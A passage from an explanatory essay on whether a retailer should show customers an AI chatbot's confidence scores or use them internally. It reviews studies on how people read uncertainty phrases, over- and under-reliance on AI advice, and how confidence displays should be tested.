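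Models don't always use these phrases as people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numbers that people attach to 115 phrases and used them to score models' answers. With GPT-4o, the scores beat two standard methods on a set of science questions but ranked answers worse than chance on arithmetic problems. The models often used words such as "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using the same word would be. The researchers therefore used graded answers from the model to fit a separate number to each phrase. That gives a company a better score, but a customer who reads "possible" will still take it in its everyday sense.

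The retailer can avoid much of this problem by choosing the phrase itself, based on how often answers with a given score have been right. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people agree closely enough on the meaning of five expressions for these to form a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The retailer can also add a range, as in "likely (60–80%)". *Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites earlier research in which such ranges brought the reader's understanding closer to the writer's. In that paper's own laboratory experiment, words and numbers led people to different decisions when the likelihood was medium or high, which is where most of the retailer's answers would fall.

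### Ignoring a score or deferring to it

People may ignore a score because it hardly ever changes. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), open models acting as clinicians rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. They gave their leading diagnosis a 4 or 5 in at least 95.9% of conversations. The average rating was 4.6 for the 20% of diagnoses with the lowest token-based certainty and 4.9 for the 20% with the highest, so a patient who saw these ratings would learn almost nothing from them.

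People can also give too little weight to useful information. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time. If the 76% held for these questions, they would have done far better by always accepting the AI's answer. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting AI answer.

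Some people defer to high confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The AI's certainty (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, of 0.12) affected their confidence more than whether its advice was correct (0.03). In a randomised experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident in their own judgements after the AI was gone.

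Deference is especially risky with verbalised confidence, which Kumaran found to be a better predictor of whether a model will keep its answer than of whether the answer is right. The retailer's staff could also defer to the score. The earlier cost calculation assumed that reviewers catch every error, but a reviewer who sees "94%" beside an answer may read it less carefully. The retailer could hide the score until the reviewer has made a decision.

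### Showing the score or acting on it

The best argument for showing scores is that only the reader knows what is at stake. A customer buying a coat as a gift to give in two months has more reason to check the return period than one who will try it on tomorrow. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday information. But asking for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They were more likely to search online or look at the sources.

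Instead of showing users the score, a company can use it only to withhold doubtful answers or refer them to staff. Do and Geyer (2025) compared the two approaches in *Hide or Highlight*, a study of 148 employees at their own company, IBM. Participants read AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong, then judged whether statements about the person were true. They could also open the person's Wikipedia page.

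| Treatment of doubtful or reliable facts | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| No marking | 78% |
| Doubtful facts highlighted | 66% |
| Reliable facts highlighted | 78% |
| Doubtful facts removed | 86% |
| Doubtful facts made vaguer | 90% |

Removing doubtful facts or making them vaguer worked significantly better than highlighting them, but not significantly better than leaving the text unmarked. Human fact-checkers supplied the labels, so the highlights were nearly as accurate as a perfect confidence score, yet people used the text no better with highlights than without them. Removing facts based on a real score would also delete some true ones, and readers might not know what they had missed.

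A company that wants its model to hold back doubtful answers should set the threshold itself rather than leave that to the model. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. The models hardly changed how often they declined to answer, even though they could state their uncertainty.

Using the score internally seems a better default for the retailer than showing it to customers. The retailer knows the consequences of errors, can test its threshold and can have a person find the right answer. Customers could instead see a link to the returns policy or a note that a member of staff will confirm the reply, which are easier to act on than "62%". Showing the score makes more sense for people with the knowledge and time to check the answer, such as programmers or the retailer's own reviewers, especially if the score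 is attached to a particular claim.

### Testing a display

A confidence display should help people make better decisions than they would with the same answers alone, and ratings of trust are not enough to show that it does. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot conversation each, with a label, a percentage, a speech bubble, sources or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment did not measure whether people made better decisions.

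A low ECE is not enough either, because it doesn't measure what readers do with the scores. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that researchers also consider the outcomes when a listener acts on a model's answer. For the retailer, this means counting separately how many customers act on wrong answers and how many needlessly check right ones.

Suppose a display leads 15 more customers in every 1,000 to check a wrong answer with staff. If each error costs $40 and each check costs $2, this saves a net $570. If the display also leads 285 customers to check answers that were right, those checks cost $570 and cancel the saving. The ECE would be the same whether 50 or 500 customers made needless checks.

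The retailer should run this test at its real error rate, because a warning that helps when half the answers are wrong may do harm when only one in twenty is wrong. It should randomly choose which customers see the display, and include a third group for whom it uses the same score only to refer answers to staff. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises testing them with a system's actual users.
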